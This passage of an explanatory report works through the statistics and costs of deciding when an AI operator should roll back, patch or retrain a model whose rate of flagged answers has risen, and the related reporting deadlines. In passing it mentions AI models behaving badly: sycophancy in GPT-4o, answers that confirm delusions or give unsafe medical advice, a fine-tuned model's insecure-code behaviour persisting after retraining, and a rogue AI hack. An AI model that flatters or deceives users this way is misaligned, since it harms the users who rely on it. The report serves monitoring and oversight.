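In the two-kinds example, a rise that has lasted five days has an 88% chance of being the long kind. Whether to roll back also depends on how much harm waiting or rolling back would do. If the flagged answers are merely annoying and rolling back means losing a much better model, it may be worth waiting even at 88%. If the answers are dangerous, a 20% chance may be enough to justify rolling back.

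### The costs on each side

When an operator reacts late, the harm continues for longer, such as the 3,000 extra bad conversations a day on a service that handles a million. Most of them may do little damage, but fixing the assistant later doesn't undo the worst ones, such as the one where a user lost spreadsheet rows. Bad answers can also end up in the next model's training data, as the goblins did, and then the company has to repair that model too.

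Engineers who react too early may spend days investigating a craze that was about to end. Rolling back a model also removes whatever the newer version did better, and a hurried rollback can introduce new faults. OpenAI had to weigh both risks when it rolled back GPT-4o.

Staff who have investigated several rises that faded on their own may also start to delay responding to alarms. If they wait two days to respond to every alarm, each real fault on this service produces 6,000 more bad conversations. This harm is easy to overlook because it occurs in later episodes.

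To compare the two sides, the operator needs a common unit, and one day's harm from the drift is convenient. Suppose the drift causes 3,000 extra bad conversations a day. If the operator would accept up to 60,000 of them to keep the new version, a rollback is as bad as 20 days' harm. A small change to the prompt might be as bad as 2 days' harm. Somebody has to judge how many flattering answers are as bad as a week of worse programming help, and statistics can't settle that. If the drift produced dangerous advice instead, the same rollback might be less bad than one day's harm.

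### Shiryaev's formulation

Albert Shiryaev put a price on both mistakes in the early 1960s. Let $\nu$ be the day the change begins and $T$ the day of the alarm. The operator chooses a rule for $T$ that minimises

$$P(T < \nu) + c\,E[(T-\nu)^+]$$

The first term is the chance of a false alarm, meaning an alarm before anything has changed. The second is the average delay in days, counting early alarms as zero, multiplied by $c$, the harm of one day's delay as a fraction of the harm of a false alarm. If a false alarm is as bad as 20 days of delay, $c = 0.05$.

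Shiryaev assumed that a change which hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each day. Under this assumption, the best rule is to calculate the probability *p* that the change has already happened every day, and to raise the alarm when *p* passes a fixed threshold. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) credits the proof to his publications of 1961, 1963 and 1978. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* explains that with a threshold of 95%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. An operator could get *p* from Hamilton's filter by setting the chance of leaving the bad regime to zero.

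*Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) treats the same problem as a choice between stopping and continuing. The penalty for continuing is *cp* per day, because delay only matters if the change has happened. The penalty for stopping is $1-p$, the chance that the alarm is false. At $p = 0.6$ and $c = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.03 for another day and 0.4 for stopping, so it is worth waiting for tomorrow's count. At $p = 0.99$, the penalty for another day rises to about 0.05 and the penalty for stopping falls to 0.01, so it is better to stop.

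Like the CUSUM's theory, this formulation assumes that the change never ends, so an operator can use Shiryaev's rule only to decide when to believe that the rate has gone up. To decide whether to make a repair, the operator must also specify the loss from repairing a change that would have ended anyway.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose the rise is real and the operator can see each day whether it is still going on. Let *R* be the cost of reacting, in days' harm, and let *h* be the chance that the episode ends by tomorrow. Reacting now costs *R*. Waiting a day, and reacting tomorrow only if the rise is still there, costs on average

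$$1 + (1-h)R$$

Waiting is cheaper if this is less than *R*, which simplifies to

$$h > \frac{1}{R}$$

The operator should wait only while the chance that the episode ends by tomorrow exceeds one day's harm divided by the cost of reacting.

Looking just one day ahead is enough in the two-kinds example because *h* keeps falling as the episode goes on, so once waiting another day isn't worthwhile, waiting longer isn't either. *h* starts at 40% and drops to 19% after three days, 5.2% after six and 3.7% after seven. If reacting does as much harm as 20 days of the drift, waiting another day is worthwhile only while *h* is at least 5%, so the operator should react after seven days.

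A cruder rule treats each day's choice as reacting now or never, and compares *R* with the total harm expected if nobody ever reacts. The table gives the reaction date and the average loss per episode under both rules, including the harm done before the reaction.

| Cost of reacting (days' harm) | Waiting rule reacts | Average cost | Now-or-never rule reacts | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
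| 2 | At once | 2.0 | At once | 2.0 |
| 5 | After 3 days | 3.4 | At once | 5.0 |
| 10 | After 5 days | 4.6 | At once | 10.0 |
| 20 | After 7 days | 6.5 | After 2 days | 9.4 |
| 40 | After 9 days | 10.0 | After 5 days | 10.7 |

With a rollback cost of 20, an operator following the now-or-never rule rolls back after two days, because never acting would lead to another 25 days of harm on average. This comparison correctly favours a rollback over permanent inaction, but it omits the option of waiting a day. The episode has a 26% chance of ending by tomorrow, and if it doesn't, the operator can roll back then. Waiting adds one day of harm and saves the equivalent of 5.3 days on average.

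Above a cost of 50, neither rule ever reacts, because even the long episodes last only 50 days on average.

The table measures days from the start of the episode. The CUSUM takes about five days to detect a rise to 16 flags, so if reacting does no more harm than 10 days of drift, the operator has usually waited long enough by the time the alarm goes off.

### Changing the assumptions

The dates depend on the mix of episodes being known, the amount of harm being known and steady, and the reaction always ending the harm. This table changes one assumption at a time, for a reaction that is as bad as 20 days of that harm.

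| Change to the example | React after |
|---|---|
| No change | 7 days |
| 5% of episodes are long, instead of 20% | 9 days |
| 50% are long | 5 days |
| 90% are long | 1 day |
| Short episodes have a 30% chance of ending each day, instead of 50% | 11 days |
| Long episodes never end by themselves | 6 days |
| Each day does twice as much harm | 5 days |
| The daily harm grows by 10% a day | 5 days |
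| The reaction has only an even chance of working | 9 days |

Evidence about the cause can shorten the wait. If the rise began with a release and affects only that release's users, the operator might start at 90% instead of 20%, and should then wait only a day, as the 90% row shows.

Reacting a few days too early or too late raises the average cost only slightly. In the original example, reacting after five or nine days instead of seven raises it by about 2%. If short episodes actually have a 30% chance of ending each day, reacting after seven days instead of the optimal eleven raises it by about 5%. The largest increases come from reacting at once, which has an average cost of 20, and from never reacting, which has an average cost of 11.6. If the long kind of episode is a bug that never goes away, the cost of never reacting has no limit.

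The last row comes from a change to the formula. If a rollback works with probability *s*, doing it a day earlier prevents only *s* days' harm on average, so the operator should wait while $h > s/R$. Halving the probability of success therefore has the same effect on this threshold as doubling $R$. If the judge has become stricter and the model hasn't changed, *s* is zero, and a rollback isn't justified however long the apparent drift lasts.

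When noisy counts hide whether an episode has ended, the three-regime filter's probability that the system will be normal tomorrow can replace *h*. With 18 flags every day, this delays the reaction by at most one day if reacting costs 5 or 20. If reacting costs 2, the delay is two days, because the filter must first detect the rise.

Irreversible harm should count at its full weight in the daily harm, so a few serious cases may outweigh thousands of trivial ones. The operator can usually reverse a rollback, so *R* should include only what is lost before the new version returns. People who think of a rollback as drastic may overestimate *R*.

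### Cheaper reactions

Operators have options between doing nothing and a full rollback. They can stop giving the new version to more users, move most users back to the old one, or patch the prompt, as OpenAI first did with GPT-4o.

Suppose a prompt patch causes a loss equal to one day's harm and halves the harm from then on. Under the formula for an unreliable rollback, this is equivalent to a fully effective reaction with a loss of two days' harm, so the operator should apply the patch at once. Each remaining day then does half as much harm, so a loss of 20 days' harm from a rollback now equals 40 days at the reduced rate, and the reasonable wait before rolling back grows from seven days to nine. The average loss per episode falls only from 6.5 to 6.0 days' harm. A patch that removed 80% of the harm would lower it to 3.3, and a later rollback would no longer be worthwhile in this example.

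But a patch makes the rise harder to track. If it removes half the excess, the expected count drops from 16 to 13, and the average evidence from each day falls from 1.52 to 0.41. The operator then needs nearly four times as many days to tell whether the rise persists. A patch may also suppress the behaviour on ordinary prompts but leave it in place elsewhere, as happened when Dubiński and colleagues gave extra training to models they had trained on insecure code.

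Limiting traffic avoids the first problem. If the operator moves 90% of users back to the old version, the harm falls by 90%, but on a service with a million conversations a day the faulty version still handles 100,000. The operator can grade 2,000 of those, and the resulting counts will be as informative as before.

### Repairs and lost evidence

The waiting rule depends on how long rises last when left alone, and operators can't observe that once they make a repair. If an early guess put 80% of episodes in the long category and an operator therefore reacts to every rise at once, they will never collect the evidence that most episodes are short. An operator who always reacts after seven days can learn how many episodes end in the first week, but not how long the rest would have lasted.

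Statisticians call a repaired episode a censored duration. It lasted at least as long as the record shows, and its natural length is unknown. The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which works out the chance of ending separately for each day, using only the episodes that nobody had yet repaired. Suppose a company has records of 20 rises:

| Day | Still going at the start | Ended by themselves | Repaired |
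|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Only three of the 20 rises (15%) lasted more than three days. But the natural survival rates were 12 out of 20 on the first day, 9 out of 12 on the second and 5 out of 6 on the third. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that 37.5% of rises would last more than three days if everyone left them alone.

Even 37.5% is probably too low if engineers mostly repair the rises that look like bugs. Recording the suspected cause of each rise before deciding on a repair would let the company make a separate estimate for each cause.

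A company could get better evidence by repairing the system for 99% of users and leaving 1% on the faulty version as a comparison group. At a million conversations a day, that group would have 30 extra bad conversations daily, compared with 3,000 if the whole service were left unrepaired. The group would still be large enough to supply the full daily sample of 2,000. If the number of bad conversations in that sample returned to 10 without a repair, the rise was transient.

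The objection is that people in the group get answers the company believes to be worse. Doctors usually justify giving patients different treatments in a trial on the grounds that nobody yet knows which is better. Here the company knows that the faulty version is worse and is unsure only how long it will stay worse. Few people would mind if the model just mentioned goblins too often, but it would be wrong to deliberately leave ordinary users on a model that confirms their delusions or gives unsafe medical advice, however useful the data.

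For harmful behaviour, a company can instead keep a copy of the faulty version and run it on current prompts without showing anyone the answers. If the unchanged copy produces the harmful behaviour less often, users have stopped asking the questions that triggered it. This method works best for single questions, because in a longer conversation the user's next message would have depended on the bad answer. As with a probe set, the copy must include the software around the model.

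### Vaccine monitoring

For decades, public health agencies have had to decide how to respond to alarms that may be false. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health maintenance organisations set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990 to look for harmful effects of vaccines in medical records. Since 2005 it has used rapid cycle analysis, which repeats a statistical test as new records arrive, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*.

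The developers first replayed old records to see what weekly monitoring would have found. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that they fairly easily detected the link between an earlier rotavirus vaccine and intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. The tests limit false alarms by spreading the permitted error over the whole monitoring period, much as the monitors for AI systems do.

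Repeated testing may not be the largest source of false alarms. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested a common form of vaccine monitoring, which compares the rate of an illness after vaccination with its usual rate. Depending on the set-up, the method wrongly raised a signal for 20% to 100% of negative controls (illnesses that the vaccines were not thought to cause), and missed no more than 20% of real effects.

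Suppose a monitor covers 100 illnesses and a vaccine causes 10 of them. With those error rates, it would find 8 to 10 of the real effects and raise 18 to 90 false signals, so 8% to 36% of its signals would be real. If each signal led to the vaccine's withdrawal, the monitoring could easily do more harm than good.

Agencies can tolerate such a monitor because they usually respond to a signal with another study. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* recommends following rapid cycle analysis with a large, well-designed comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, because the early samples are too small to rule out other explanations. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* describes several such steps in the investigation of heart inflammation after mRNA covid-19 vaccines. Individual case reports in Israel and the United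 States came first. Researchers then compared the number of cases with the number expected, and examined the signal in rapid cycle analyses planned in advance.

An AI company can take the same steps much faster. It can re-grade the flagged conversations, run its probe set and compare versions within hours, and these checks cost far less than a rollback. The company can therefore start them on weak signs of drift and still require strong evidence before rolling back.

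The vaccine researchers also used their negative controls to recalibrate the method. This brought false signals down to the intended rate, but the method then missed more real effects. An operator could similarly count how often the alarm goes off after releases that can't have affected the answers, such as a change to a button's colour. If it goes off after one in five of these releases, an alarm after a real update is weaker evidence than the stated error rate implies.

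### When to retrain

Retraining costs more than a rollback, and machine-learning researchers have studied its timing separately. The conventional strategy is to retrain whenever a monitor detects a substantial shift. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) covers cases where a shift hardly affects the questions people ask. If the prices of studio flats change but users mostly ask about mansions, whose prices haven't changed, retraining a price model may not improve its answers enough to justify the cost. The paper weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of staleness, which is the performance lost by keeping the old model.

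*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) also rejects an automatic response to each detected shift. Its objective combines retraining cost with average performance over a chosen period, so deciding when to retrain requires a forecast of future performance.

A simple calculation shows why the detection of a change is a poor trigger. Suppose the daily sample gains one extra flag each day after training, as in the slow ramp, and retraining resets the count at a cost equal to 200 flags. If the operator retrains every *T* days, the average daily cost is about

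$$\frac{200}{T} + \frac{T}{2}$$

which is lowest at $T = 20$, where it comes to 20 flags a day. Retraining every five days, soon after a monitor could detect the ramp, would cost 42.5.

An operator facing a shock waits because the problem may disappear, whereas one facing a ramp expects the problem to get steadily worse and waits to spread a fixed cost over more days. The retraining papers deal mainly with gradual deterioration, so their methods would have to account for the chance of recovery before they could help with a viral craze. Retraining on data from a craze that is about to end could even leave the model slightly worse for ordinary use.

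### Reporting deadlines

A company may also have to report an incident before it knows whether the problem will last. The main rules stood as follows in December 2026:

| Rule | Status | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Covers high-risk systems, most rules for which start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Becoming aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
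| EU code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models | Covers companies that have signed it | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk |

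It is a little unclear when Article 73 takes effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems and the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but it doesn't name Article 73 among the delayed provisions. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates, but the law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the delayed duties. A duty on providers of high-risk systems probably has little effect until the law classifies some systems as high-risk.

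A rise in a behaviour rate from 0.5% to 0.8% does not by itself trigger any of these deadlines. California's law mostly concerns death, bodily injury and catastrophic harm, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). It did not cover the 2026 OpenAI hack, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). For most rises in flattery, invented facts or broken output, the operator can follow the waiting rule without a legal deadline.

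When an incident is serious enough, the deadlines limit how long the company may wait to report it, not how long it may take to decide on a repair. Fifteen days would cover every wait in the table of reaction dates, but 72 hours would cover only the shortest. A company can still report on the third day and be watching the count on the seventh. The statute reproduced by Counsel Stack lets a developer in California amend its report later, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the same option in New York. Waiting for certainty before reporting is riskier in New York, because the reporting period there can begin as soon as the company has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

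The EU's 15 days are an outer limit. The text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page requires a report immediately after the provider establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate and take corrective action without delay, but until it has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Saving a copy of the faulty version before a rollback would make it easier to comply and would preserve the evidence needed to learn whether the fault would have lasted.

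The code of practice, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires updates at least every four weeks while a serious incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Under the code, an incident is resolved only when the company has taken corrective measures. Even if a serious incident fades by itself, the company therefore has to keep reporting on it until it has dealt with the risk of recurrence.
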